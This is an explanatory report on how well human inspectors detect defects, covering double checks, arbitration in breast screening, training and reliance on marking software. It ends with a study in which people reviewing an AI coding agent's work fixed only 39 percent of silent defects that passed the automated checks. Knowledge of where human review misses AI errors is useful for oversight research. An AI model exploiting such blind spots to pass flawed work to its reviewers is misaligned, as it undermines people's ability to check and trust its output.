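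The method could still work where a gauge or a quick electrical test can show whether a mark is a defect. The inspector would point to the most suspicious mark on each part, and the part would be rejected if it failed the test, so nobody would have to make the yes-or-no judgement that brought the effect back. This is realistic only if the test is cheap enough to use on every part, and it won't help with a stain that only a person can judge.

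### One defect in a million

Defects can become too rare for it to make sense for people to inspect every item. In See and colleagues' paper, Drury writes that people become ineffective at detecting defects in tightly coupled production systems, where manufacturers expect and achieve defect rates of about one in a million.

An inspector who spends ten seconds on each item would need about 2,800 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work, to come across one such defect on average. With a false rejection rate of 5 percent, the inspector would throw away about 50,000 good items in that time, or 1,000 with a rate of 0.1 percent, and might still miss the defective one.

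The experiments provide little evidence of how likely that miss is. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in Caruso and colleagues' analysis had targets in 2 to 5 percent of displays, and few had them in less than 1 percent. Even the ultra-rare items in Airport Scanner were probably far more common than one in a million.

Drury's alternative is to look for the conditions that lead to defects, such as a shift in the average of a measured dimension.

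## Adding a second inspection

When one inspector misses too many defects, an obvious remedy is to have someone else inspect the items again. The usual calculation makes this look very effective. If each inspector misses 20 percent of defects, two should miss 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent, and three should miss 0.8 percent. In the batch with 200 defective vials, misses would fall from 40 to 8 with a second inspector and to 1 or 2 with a third.

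The calculation works only if the misses are independent, meaning that the second inspector is as likely to catch a defect the first one missed as any other defect. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* calls the belief in such gains a widespread misconception, because inspecting one item twice isn't like inspecting two separate items.

### Why the second inspector catches less

Suppose 160 of the 200 defects are easy and 40 are hard. Any inspector catches an easy defect 95 percent of the time and a hard one 20 percent of the time.

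| Inspectors | Easy defects missed | Hard defects missed | Detection rate | Rate if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 32 | 80% | 80% |
| Two | 0.4 | 25.6 | 87% | 96% |
| Three | 0.02 | 20.5 | 90% | 99.2% |

The second inspector is exactly as good as the first but catches only 14 of the 40 defects that are left, because 32 of those 40 are hard. In general, if m is the average miss rate and V is the variance of the miss rate from one defect to another,

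share of defects that both inspectors miss = m² + V.

Here m² is 0.04 and V is 0.09, which add up to 13 percent. The usual calculation leaves out V, which is zero only when every defect is equally hard to find.

In the example, a second inspection still catches another 7 percent of all defects. Statistical Engineering understates this benefit when it claims that repeated inspections won't improve the chance of detection. That would be true if inspectors always caught some defects and never caught the rest.

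Rarity also makes defects harder for the second inspector to detect, because the first has already removed most of them. *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986), a modelling study, calls the fall in detection at successive stages the "fault rate effect" and says it limits what reinspection can achieve.

### Two readers in breast screening

Some of the best measurements of the effect of a second inspection come from medicine, because hospitals can follow patients long enough to learn of cancers that both inspections missed. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues followed 99,013 Dutch mammograms for about two years in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018). Two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the other's verdict, and the screening programme recalled the woman for more tests if either thought it necessary.

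The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found another 82. A separate check of the radiographers' opinions led to 6 more, and 162 were found before the next screening. The first readers therefore found 71 percent of these 866 cancers, and the two readers together found 81 percent. If the two readers' misses had been independent, the second readers would have found about 178 of the 250 cancers the first readers missed, more than twice as many as they did.

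Shared difficulty probably explains only part of that gap. Some of the 162 later cancers may not have been visible at screening, in which case no number of readers would have found them. Coolen and colleagues caution that radiologists might read differently without a second reader to back them up, so a lone reader might score higher or lower than 71 percent.

The second readers found 82 extra cancers but caused 530 false recalls, or about 6.5 per cancer, compared with 3.8 for the first readers. The extra invasive cancers were also more often of the lowest grade (59 percent, against 40 percent for the first readers), and some small, low-grade cancers would never have harmed the patient. A plant can similarly overestimate the benefit of a second inspection if it counts the extra detections without checking whether they are mostly minor defects.

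Coolen and colleagues still favour two readers. Radiologists accounted for less than a tenth of the 66-euro cost of each examination, so a second reading added little. A second inspection is harder to justify in a factory where the inspector's time is most of the cost.

### Either, both or a third

A plant with two verdicts on each item needs a rule for combining them. It can reject the item if either inspector rejects it, reject it only if both do, or ask a third person to decide when they disagree. The table assumes that the third person is as accurate as the other two and doesn't know their verdicts. For the false rejection columns, it also assumes that the inspectors' mistakes on good items are independent.

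| Rule | Detection, independent misses | Detection, easy and hard defects | False rejection if each inspector rejects 5% of good items | False rejection if each rejects 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 80% | 80% | 5% | 35% |
| Either rejects | 96% | 87% | 10% | 58% |
| Both must reject | 64% | 73% | 0.3% | 12% |
| A third decides | 90% | 81.5% | 0.7% | 28% |

With the 35 percent false rejection rate from the Sandia experiment, letting either inspector reject would discard 58 percent of the plant's good parts. "Both must reject" wastes very few good parts but catches fewer defects than one inspector does. With a mix of easy and hard defects, a third person mainly saves good items and barely improves detection. In practice, inspectors tend to wrongly reject the same odd-looking good items, so "either rejects" wastes somewhat fewer than the table shows, and the other two rules save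 somewhat fewer.

The differences shrink if the inspectors adjust their criteria to suit the rule. Suppose the plant will accept losing 5 percent of good vials in total. Each inspector can then wrongly reject only 2.5 percent of good vials under "either rejects", but 22 percent under "both must reject". With the vial inspector's d′ of 2.49 and independent errors, the first rule catches 91 percent of defects and the second catches 92 percent. *The Two-Inspector Problem*, which used a fuller model, similarly found that once each inspector had the best incentives, the method of combining verdicts changed the system's performance by only 5 to 10 percent.

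Before hiring a second inspector, a plant should ask how much it could gain by having its current inspector reject more readily. In the example with easy and hard defects, two inspectors under "either rejects" catch 87 percent of defects and reject about 10 percent of good vials. According to signal detection theory, one inspector who lowered their criterion for rejection until they also rejected 10 percent of good vials would catch about 84 percent of defects. More than half of the improvement comes from rejecting more vials, and the second inspector adds only about three percentage points. However, a second inspector might catch defects that the first never looks at, which a lower criterion can't do.

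### Arbitration in England

English breast screening uses a form of "a third decides". Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1.1 million women. When the two readers disagreed, a third reader or a small group decided whether to recall the woman. For 382,490 of the women, the second reader couldn't see the first reader's opinion on the screen:

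| | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's verdicts | 19,456 (5.1%) | 3,066 |
| Second reader's verdicts | 18,103 (4.7%) | 3,226 |
| After arbitration | 15,149 (4.0%) | 3,355 |

Two readings with arbitration found 289 more cancers and recalled 4,307 fewer women than the first readers alone. The readers disagreed about only 3.6 percent of the women, so arbitration added little work to the two readings.

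These results look better than the table of rules partly because an arbiter who knows what a colleague has flagged can look straight at it without searching for it. The figures also make arbitration look better than it is, because doctors confirm a cancer only after recalling the woman, so a cancer that the arbiters wrongly dismissed isn't counted in any row. However, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites earlier studies that found arbitration loses few cancers.

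Cooper and colleagues also compared second readers who could see the first reader's verdict with those who couldn't. When the first reader had recalled the woman, second readers disagreed 39 percent of the time if they couldn't see that verdict and 33 percent of the time if they could. When the first reader had passed her, seeing the verdict made almost no difference. Second readers apparently hesitate to overrule a recall, and each time they agree with a mistaken one, the case skips arbitration.

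The screening centres chose whether to hide the first verdict, so other differences between centres may account for some of this. But in an earlier Dutch study without arbitration, which Cooper and colleagues cite, the programme detected 83 percent of cancers when second readers couldn't see the first verdict and 76 percent when they could.

Discussion between inspectors seems to carry a similar risk. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Inspectors who want to discuss their findings should therefore record their own verdicts first.

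### Re-inspecting only the doubtful items

A full second inspection roughly doubles the work. Repeating only the verdicts that the first inspector wasn't sure of takes less. See tested this in the second stage of the Sandia experiment, when inspectors re-examined the foil tabs that had left an earlier inspector unsure. The final analysis, reported in 2015, found that the second look was neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve overall accuracy. Before the experiment finished, See had thought it might improve accuracy.

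A likely reason is that inspectors have no doubts about defects they never noticed. In the earlier casting example, with 20 seconds per casting, two-thirds of the misses were defects the inspector never found. Unless something else about those castings looked odd, the inspector would have passed them confidently, and no one would have looked again. The doubtful items that do get a second look are often borderline, and a second inspector may find them just as hard to judge.

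English breast screening also gives extra attention to a small share of cases, but it selects the ones on which two readers disagree after both have read every case. These include many cancers that one reader passed without hesitation. This approach requires a full second reading, which the Sandia method was meant to avoid.

### Whether people relax when someone else checks

Outside medicine, the evidence for double checks is weak. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found only nine studies that compared two people with one, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Most of the studies were only of fair quality, so they don't prove that second checks are useless. Shared difficulty can't fully explain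 the results, because the second inspector improved detection even in the example with hard defects.

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner, and expected only the team's result to count, cross-checked the system less and found 25 percent fewer of its failures than people working alone. As a result, the two partners together did no better than one person.

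For example, suppose an inspector catches 80 percent of defects when working alone, and that rate falls by 25 percent, to 60 percent, when there is a second inspector. Two such inspectors would together catch 84 percent if their misses were independent, but could easily catch less than 80 percent if they tended to miss the same defects.

In the same experiments, people in pairs who expected feedback on their own performance worked about as well as people working alone, and these pairs outperformed individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* also found that expecting individual feedback reduced the loss of effort. A plant can therefore preserve the benefit of a second inspection by scoring each inspector separately and telling them that it does.

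A second inspector can also put in less effort as they learn that the first one is accurate. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the defects that the first had let through.

The 2023 study replaced the first human inspector with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults, uncovering each picture bit by bit with a mouse. Half worked alone, and the other half received pictures on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but after that five defects were unmarked. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while those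 given the robot's marks found 3.3.

The two groups uncovered equally large areas of the boards, spent the same time on them and felt equally responsible for the result. The researchers conclude that the students who inspected after the robot looked less attentively. A supervisor who checked only that the second inspector spent enough time on each item wouldn't notice this.

The evidence is thin, because it rests on five defects per person and the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so the robot and student together caught about 98 percent, compared with about 80 percent for students working alone. Inattention roughly doubled the number of defects missed, from 0.8 to 1.7 per session, but a student without the robot would have missed about 19.

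Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, found no loafing. People who believed that someone else would repeat their evaluation of test data put in as much effort as people working alone. Those who checked after a supposedly more experienced colleague did better than expected. Bertović suggests that they may have been compensating for their partner, but also points to limitations in the method. It may also be that these people had only heard that their colleague was good, while those in the chemical experiment had watched a partner get nearly everything right. If so, a double check will look better in a short trial than after six months.

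### Pairing a person with a machine

A machine's performance doesn't drop because someone else is also inspecting, and it may miss different defects from the ones people miss. See and colleagues report that a 1993 study by Hou, Lin and Drury found that people, sensors and computers together typically performed better than any one of them. *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) used the same kind of model as the 1986 study of two inspectors to look for the best way to combine people and machines, and warns that the fault rate effect limits this kind of reinspection too.

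Breast screening allows a direct comparison between software and a second person. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* reviews a British trial by Gilbert and colleagues, run in 2006 and 2007, in which 28,204 mammograms were read both by two people and by one person using software that marked suspicious areas. The single reader with software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 3.9 percent of the women, while the two readers found 7.06 per 1,000 and recalled 3.4 percent. The software therefore replaced almost all of the second reader's detections, but led to about five more recalls per 1,000 women. The readers were experienced and the images were scanned films, so the result is weak evidence about current software.

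### Estimating the gain before paying for it

A plant can measure what a second inspection would add by having two inspectors judge the same set of test items, whose condition is already known, and counting the defects that both miss. The inspectors work without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose the set has 120 defective items and each inspector misses 24. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 5 of the same items. If both miss 16 of the same items, the second inspector catches 8 of the first one's 24 misses, and the detection rate rises from 80 to 87 percent.

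This estimate is rough because it is based on so few misses. The Wilson interval for the share of the first inspector's misses that the second would catch is 18 to 53 percent, or 7 to 21 of the 40 vials missed in the batch.

The same test measures how many more good items the second inspector would scrap. Suppose the second vial inspector catches 14 of the 40 missed vials and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 9,310 good ones that the first accepted, or about 466. That is 33 wasted vials for each extra detection, compared with 3 for the first inspector. If a missed vial costs as much as 50 wasted ones, the second inspection saves the equivalent of 700 vials and wastes 466, for a net gain of 234. At ten seconds per vial, it also takes 26 hours, so it pays only if that labor costs less than 234 vials. Someone who assumed that the two inspectors' misses were independent would expect 32 extra detections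 and a net gain of 1,134 vials.

A plant still needs a test set to estimate how many defects both inspectors miss, because estimating this from the overlap in their finds assumes that they miss defects independently. Biologists use the same method to estimate a fish population by catching, marking and catching again. In the example with easy and hard defects, the true total is 200, and each inspector is expected to find 160, with 146 found by both. The formula gives 160 × 160 / 146, or about 175 defects in total. The inspectors have found 174 between them, so the estimate implies that only one is left, when they have actually missed 26.

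Even a proper test set can make a second inspection look better than it is, because it doesn't reproduce how rare defects are after the first inspection or how the second inspector comes to trust the first. Once the double check is running, the plant can slip marked defective items in among those the first inspector has accepted and count how many the second inspector catches.

### Making the two inspections less alike

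A second inspection with a lower detection rate can be the better choice if it catches defects the first tends to miss. Suppose the second inspector in the example uses a method suited to the hard defects, which catches 70 percent of those but only 50 percent of the easy ones. Alone, this inspector catches 54 percent of all defects. Adding this inspector to the first raises detection to 93 percent, while adding one who is as good as the first but works the same way raises it to only 87 percent. The same reasoning applies to an AI reviewer that checks work after a person or another AI system.

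There are several ways to make the second inspection catch what the first one misses:

- **Method:** An electrical test can find cracks that are too fine to see, and an inspector's fingertips can find damage on the edge of a blade that a photograph hides.
- **Angle:** Detection depended heavily on the angle of view in the engine-blade experiment, so a second look from the same angle would mostly miss the same defects.
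- **Order:** Two inspectors who follow the same scan path leave the same gaps, so the second can start from the other end of the item. Taking the batch in reverse also means that the items the first inspector saw when tired reach the second one early.
- **Defect assignment:** One inspector can look for cracks and the other for particles, which gives each of them fewer types to keep in mind.

The drawback of dividing the defect types between two inspectors is that each defect gets only one proper look if the inspectors ignore each other's types. Any gain then has to come from a better search. If one general inspector catches a type of defect 80 percent of the time, a specialist would have to catch it 87 percent of the time to match the two general inspections in the example. A plant can compare the two arrangements on the same test set, with the same total inspection time, before choosing.

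## Training, feedback and aids for inspectors

Before paying for a second inspection, a plant can try to improve the first by training its inspectors, giving them more information or providing job aids. Inspectors can get the information before they inspect, as feedforward (such as which defects to expect), or afterwards, as feedback on whether their verdicts were right. A job aid is anything an inspector uses during the work to support memory or eyesight, such as a defect catalogue or a magnifier.

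Most of these remedies mainly improve either search or judgement, so the plant should first find out which of the two causes its misses.

### Training the search

In the earlier casting example, an inspector who searched each casting at random for 20 seconds detected 80 percent of the defects. A perfectly systematic search would raise that to 92 percent. Learning a scan path could not raise it further, because the remaining misses are errors of judgement.

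Trainees can learn a scan path by following a cursor that moves across a picture of the item in a fixed pattern. *Training for Systematic Search Using a Job Aid* describes such a cursor, which the researchers also used to look for the best search speed.

*Better Than Hit or Miss*, by Peters, Stone and colleagues, reports that teaching foundry inspectors to scan in rows increased the share of a casting's surface that they examined. The inspectors still had trouble telling acceptable surfaces from unacceptable ones.

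Training people to search better can also increase false alarms. Embrey describes a 1973 experiment by Powers and colleagues in which people looked for military targets in aerial photographs. Practice in structured search helped them find more targets, but they also raised more false alarms, probably because they came across more harmless objects. Another method, adapted from speed reading, taught people to make shorter fixations and take in a wider area. It halved their search time without changing their accuracy.

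Trainees can also learn by seeing where an expert looks. See and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which novices were shown an expert's gaze in real time during a virtual-reality aircraft inspection, and their search and detection improved. But trainees who copy an expert also pick up the expert's bad habits. A novice who copied the engine-blade inspectors, for example, would learn to neglect the middle of the blade.

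### Lighting and magnification

Better lighting helps search if it makes defects visible farther from where the inspector is looking. Suppose new lamps make that distance 1.4 times as long. Each fixation then covers twice the area, and the mean search time in the casting example falls from 10 seconds to 5. In 20 seconds the inspector locates 98 percent of the defects, and the overall detection rate rises from 80 to 90 percent without any training.

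Searching a whole surface can take much longer under magnification, because doubling the magnification makes the surface fill four times as much of the inspector's view. If the defects are visible without a lens, it makes sense to search by eye and use the lens only to judge doubtful marks.

Inspectors should also all use the same magnification. *Trainings the Problem Or Is It* (1985) describes a factory where operators had different lenses, so some saw defects that others couldn't. Defects found with one piece of equipment couldn't always be confirmed with another, and more training wouldn't have made the operators agree.

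### Touch as well as sight

Inspectors can find damage by touch that they miss by eye. In *Comparison of Visual and Visual–Tactile Inspection of Aircraft Engine Blades* (Aust, Mitrovic and Pons, 2021), two inspectors, two engineers and two assembly operators examined blades on a screen, by eye, and by both eye and touch. The detection rates in the table are calculated from the published results for each type of damage, which imply 21 damaged blades and five undamaged ones.

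| Method | Detection | False rejection | Correct verdicts | Average time per blade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a screen | 73% | 40% | 70.5% | 18 seconds |
| By eye | 79% | 33% | 76.9% | 25 seconds |
| By eye and touch | 90% | 43% | 84.0% | 22 seconds |

Touch helped most with dents, raising detection from 63 to 87 percent, and with nicks, raising it from 67 to 83 percent. Four of the six people gave more correct verdicts with touch than by eye alone, one gave the same number, and one gave fewer.

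Part of the improvement in detection may have come from rejecting more blades. Discriminability (d′) rose from about 1.25 by eye to 1.48 with touch. If people using touch had wrongly rejected 33 percent of good blades, as they did by eye, they would have detected about 85 percent of the damaged ones, so better discrimination would account for about half of the 11-point gain. This split is very uncertain because the two false rejection rates differ by only three verdicts out of 30.

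Feeling the blade as well as looking at it still takes little extra effort for an inspector who is already holding it. Touch isn't possible in a borescope inspection, and it would be a bad idea on a surface that fingerprints can spoil.

### What experience taught the lens inspectors

*Quality control in the optical industry* (Rebsamen, Boucheix and Fayol, 2010) is the most detailed factory study of inspector training. The inspectors held each eyeglass lens in front of a fluorescent tube and had about five seconds to find defects that were mostly a few tenths of a millimetre across. Whether a defect was acceptable depended on its severity, which of three zones of the lens it was in, how many other defects there were and the type of lens.

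Until then, new inspectors had learned mainly on the job. Colleagues told them how to hold and dust a lens, but not how to search it or judge how severe a defect was.

To find out what the training should contain, the researchers compared nine supervisors, each with more than 15 years of experience, with nine operators who had less than a year. Both groups judged the same 50 lenses without the usual time limit.

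| | Supervisors | Newer operators |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of barely unacceptable lenses | 57% | 69% |
| Detection of clearly unacceptable lenses | 79% | 92% |
| False rejection of lenses with an acceptable defect | 10% | 17% |
| False rejection of lenses with no defect | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Average time for a correct verdict | 8.0 seconds | 11.2 seconds |

Overall, the supervisors detected 68 percent of the bad lenses and wrongly rejected 4.4 percent of the good ones. The newer operators detected 81 percent and wrongly rejected 8.5 percent. Those rates give a d′ of about 2.2 for both groups. Long experience seems to have made the supervisors faster and more willing to accept lenses, but no better at telling good ones from bad.

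Rebsamen and colleagues report d′ values of 10.65 for the supervisors and 8.29 for the others. These can't be right, because people with a d′ above 8 would make almost no errors.

When the 18 participants in the experiment only had to say whether a lens had any defect, they overlooked the defect in 11 percent of the barely unacceptable lenses. They accepted 37 percent of the same lenses when they had to decide whether each lens was acceptable. Most of these misses were therefore errors of judgement, which a better scan path wouldn't have prevented.

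### Teaching the standard

Inspectors can learn a standard from limit samples, which are items with a defect that is barely acceptable or barely unacceptable. The plant can keep these samples beside the work as a job aid or have inspectors practice with them until they remember the limit.

Rebsamen and colleagues compared the two approaches with 30 new recruits. Half judged each defect against a yardstick showing the boundaries between four levels of severity. The other half saw the yardstick at the start and then judged from memory. Everyone practised on 24 lenses and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They then took a test on 20 other lenses and another test 48 hours later.

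Across the two tests, the memory group was right 70 percent of the time and the yardstick group 65 percent, but the difference wasn't significant. The memory group was ahead in the first test but not in the second.

This is weak evidence against keeping samples beside the work. Two days is too short to show whether remembered standards drift over months, as they may when a product or its defects change. Both groups also improved between the tests, perhaps partly because they had seen the same lenses before.

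Other recruits learned to recognise five types of defect from typical examples, which is roughly what a defect catalogue provides. After a session of about 45 minutes, they correctly named more than 85 percent of the defects, including some that looked quite different from the examples. Inspectors need to tell defect types apart when each type has a different limit, though this is a separate skill from finding defects.

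See and colleagues also recommend teaching inspectors how defects affect a part's function, to reduce false alarms. For example, an inspector who understands why a crease in a foil tab is harmless has a reason not to flag it.

### Practice and feedback

Training works better when trainees have to respond. In *Training programs for inspection* (Czaja and Drury, 1981), 42 people of different ages learned a complex inspection task. Only one of the two training programs required a response at every stage. People who had to respond made fewer errors afterwards, specifically of the types the program had addressed.

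Chaney and Teel used a similar principle in the late 1960s with inspectors of machined parts and photomasks (the patterned plates used to make microchips). According to Embrey, the inspectors examined test items with typical defects and then learned how they had done. A plant that already has a test set of items whose condition is known can use some of them for practice, but it should keep the rest for testing, because people will remember the items they have practised on.

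It is less clear how soon the feedback has to come. In the lens study, half of the recruits who learned the defect types got feedback after every answer, and the other half got it after each block of trials. Immediate feedback led to more correct answers, but only in the first block. Practice sets should contain plenty of defects, because constant feedback may increase misses when defects are rare.

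Other studies that Embrey reviews suggest what the feedback should contain:

- In 1965, Martinek gave interpreters of aerial photographs either a guide to what targets look like or an analysis of mistakes that earlier interpreters had often made. Those with the analysis raised fewer false alarms and found about as many targets.
- In 1971, Cockrell and Sadacca had members of a team search the same photograph separately and then discuss the results straight away. The weakest members improved most.

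A plant could apply both ideas by having inspectors judge the same parts separately each week and then go through the ones they got wrong.

Good training can also save time. Embrey describes a 1974 program by Brock and colleagues for people who examine X-ray images of materials. Trainees saw examples of each defect, practised with full feedback, and repeated a module if they failed its test. The average time needed to reach the required standard fell from 80 hours to 10.9 hours. This doesn't mean the trainees became better inspectors than those who took 80 hours.

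The evidence for feedforward is mixed. Embrey describes one experiment in which people discriminated better when they knew which type of defect to expect. In a 1975 experiment by Zunzanyika and Drury, however, inspectors given feedforward, feedback or both improved no more than a control group that only practised. A warning is probably most useful when the usual defects change, for example when a worn mould starts producing a new kind of flaw. The warning also has to be right, since inspectors told to look for cracks may pay less attention to other defects.

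### Gains measured on the line

An improvement in a training room doesn't prove that fewer defects reach customers, so results from actual production are especially valuable.

The lens factory trained 15 new inspectors over 12 months. They began with 20 hours of basic instruction, then alternated between practice and production. At first the trainers marked the defects on the practice lenses, but they later removed the marks and mixed the defect types. Trainees repeated each series of 28 lenses until they got more than 90 percent right.

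After six months, the trainees did as well as the experts on good lenses, but the experts still found more defects and correctly rejected more bad lenses. After 12 months, the average error rate in checks of lenses from the production line was 2.19 percent for the trainees and 1.69 percent for the experts.

The results are encouraging, but they can't show how much the program contributed, because the factory had no comparison group that learned the old way. Such a group might have done just as well after a year. The two error rates also combine misses with false rejections, so the trainees' detection rate on the line is unknown.

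The glassworks provides stronger evidence that inspection improved, because its records cover the same line before and after the change. Special examiners had always rechecked samples of the inspectors' work. Management moved them to a point just after the inspection, so inspectors got the results much sooner. *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* reports that this halved the share of faults missed. Embrey describes eleven weeks of results after the move, long enough to show that the improvement wasn't just an initial reaction. But no group of inspectors kept the slower feedback for comparison, so something else that changed at the same time may have helped.

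Training also helped inspectors on a line that made precision metal components. After the earlier comparison of inspectors with a prototype machine, Kleiner and Drury (1993) analysed the task and designed training for the inspectors (*Design and evaluation of an inspection training programme*). Performance improved in both individual tests and plant-wide statistics, which makes it less likely that the inspectors had only become better at the test.

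Changing the job can help without any training. *Sample records for visual inspection process*, a collection of research abstracts, describes a circuit-board factory whose rejects cost $298,240 a year. The factory reduced the use of magnifying glasses, introduced templates with less glare and set a fixed inspection sequence. Inspectors also stopped checking components that an electrical test already covered. Customers then found fewer defects, and the inspectors had less eye strain and fewer headaches. The factory made these changes at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most.

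### Why choosing better inspectors has disappointed

Inspectors differ greatly in how well they perform, but it is hard to hire only the good ones because it is difficult to predict who they will be. See and colleagues report that in experiments with more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners, differences between people often mattered far more than anything the researchers changed.

The researchers tested the screeners' general intelligence, eyesight, visual search and ability to rotate shapes mentally. No test or group of tests explained more than 4 percent of the variance in the screeners' accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.2.

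Suppose inspectors' detection rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and an employer hires the applicants who score in the top fifth on a test with that correlation. On average, their detection rate will be only about 2.8 percentage points higher than that of people hired at random. If the employer hires the top half, the gain falls to 1.6 points.

Some earlier tests for predicting inspectors' performance looked more promising. In 1945, Sartain found a correlation of 0.79 between scores on a set of standard industrial tests and supervisors' ratings of inspectors, but the supervisors may have been rewarding effort and cooperation. The Harris Inspection Test, a short written test for inspectors, predicted performance on three of four electronics inspection tasks, but later failed to predict the performance of 26 inspectors of machined parts. Two other tests in the machined-parts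 study had a combined correlation of 0.75 with performance, but the researchers had picked them from a larger set because they worked best. With only 26 people, some of that correlation was probably due to chance.

Another candidate was the embedded figures test, in which people look for a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing. In 1968, Thornton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on the test and success at finding buildings in aerial photographs. A later study of airline pilots found no significant relation. Embrey suggests that the pilots were too similar to show one, since almost all of them were good at the test. The same problem may have lowered the correlations among baggage screeners, who had already been hired and trained. But the screeners' tests also included embedded figures, so an employer has little reason to rely on this kind of test.

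Inspection may also involve more than one ability. The airline inspectors who looked for cracks both in panels and in a real Boeing 737 ranked very differently on the two tasks, so a general test can't predict both results well.

An eye test is still worthwhile as a minimum requirement, since someone who can't see the defect can't reject it. Beyond that, the best test is probably a sample of the job, with the plant's own products and enough defective items to give a useful score. Applicants would need some training first, or the test would mostly measure who had done similar work before.

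### When software marks the suspect areas

Machine-vision software can do much of the searching by drawing a box around anything unusual in an image. The inspector then judges what is in the box. This division of labor seems sensible because people are usually worse at searching than at judging.

The benefit depends on how many defects the software marks and on how well the inspector still searches for the others. If the software marks a share m of the defects, the inspector rejects a share a of the marked ones and detects a share u of the unmarked ones, then

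detection rate = m × a + (1 − m) × u.

The table uses the casting inspector, who detects 80 percent of defects without help and rejects 92 percent of those found.

| Share of defects the software marks | Inspector detects 80% of unmarked defects | Inspector detects 60% of them | Inspector looks only at the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| 90% | 91% | 89% | 83% |
| 70% | 88% | 82% | 64% |
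| 50% | 86% | 76% | 46% |

Very good software helps even an inspector who stops searching. Software that marks only half the defects helps a careful inspector but does harm if the inspector relies on it.

The inspector is likely to become somewhat less attentive, like the students who overlooked more circuit-board defects after a reliable robot had left them unmarked. Even an equally careful inspector may find fewer unmarked defects, because the defects that software misses may also be hard for people to find.

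A high overall detection rate can hide frequent misses of one type of defect. One program tested in *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* (2022) compared the outline of an engine blade with that of an undamaged blade and drew a box around any difference. Such a program could easily miss a surface crack that leaves the outline unchanged. An inspector who trusted the boxes would then miss the crack too, even if the program found nicks very well. The study tested people and machines separately, so it doesn't show how much inspectors would rely on the boxes.

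Pointing out marks to inspectors can also make them reject more good items. In the casting example, the inspector overlooked most of the harmless marks on good castings and mistook a tenth of the rest for defects, so the false rejection rate was only 3.9 percent. If software pointed out every mark and every defect, the same inspector would reject 10 percent of good castings and 92 percent of defective ones. In a batch of 10,000 castings, of which 2 percent are defective, the plant would catch 25 more defective castings and throw away about 595 more good ones.

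*Automated Visual Inspection* (Klein, 2026) describes recent systems of this kind and was written for Zetamotion, which supplies them. Klein reports that inspection time at a maker of glass for aircraft interiors fell from more than 20 minutes per panel to seconds, with a "detection accuracy" of 99.99 percent, and that inspection errors at a roofing plant fell by 90 percent. These are a vendor's claims, and Klein doesn't give a detection rate for software and inspectors working together. If the 99.99 percent is a share of correct verdicts, the software could still have missed many defects.

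In the systems Klein describes, inspectors correct the software's results and the software learns from the corrections. This works well when the software marks a defect that isn't there, because the inspector sees the mark and can reject it. It works less well when the software misses a defect, because if the inspector misses it too, nobody makes a correction and the software may learn that such items are good. Klein reports that the number of corrections falls as the software improves, but it would also fall if inspectors stopped looking outside the areas the software marks.

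Before a plant relies on software that marks defects, it can test whether inspectors depend on the marks too much. The test set needs defects the software marked, defects it missed and good items it marked by mistake. Inspectors should judge the set once with the marks and once without, in a different order and some weeks apart. If they find fewer of the defects the software missed when the marks are shown, they are relying on the software too much.

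The test should come after several weeks of normal use, because inspectors need time to learn how far they can trust the marks. If inspectors turn out to rely too much on the marks, the plant can have them record a verdict before they see the marks. This gives up most of the time saved, because inspectors then have to search every item themselves. It is easiest to justify for dangerous defects that the software often misses.

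## What people catch when they review the work of AI agents

Automated tests flag possible defects in an AI agent's code, much as marking software does in an image of a casting. In both cases, the worry is that people will stop looking for defects the software didn't flag. In recent experiments, researchers have given people faulty work from agents and counted how many of the errors those people found.

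### Silent and visible defects in code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote small Python functions with the help of a coding agent. Most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each person did six tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and code that visibly failed in two.

A defect was silent if the code still passed the automated checks required before a participant could hand it over. A visible failure, such as a function that returned nothing, made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent about it.

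People readily recognised the visible failures. The study has no detection rate for them, because nobody could finish a task until the checks passed. Much of their success was therefore due to the checks, but the result is still encouraging for anyone who can write a test that makes a silent defect visible.

Participants did much worse with silent defects. They fixed 28 of 71, or 39 percent, and handed over the other 43. The rate varied greatly from task to task:

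| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Leaves out people who had already attended another class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Uses the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps a person's first entry in the file, not their earliest request | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
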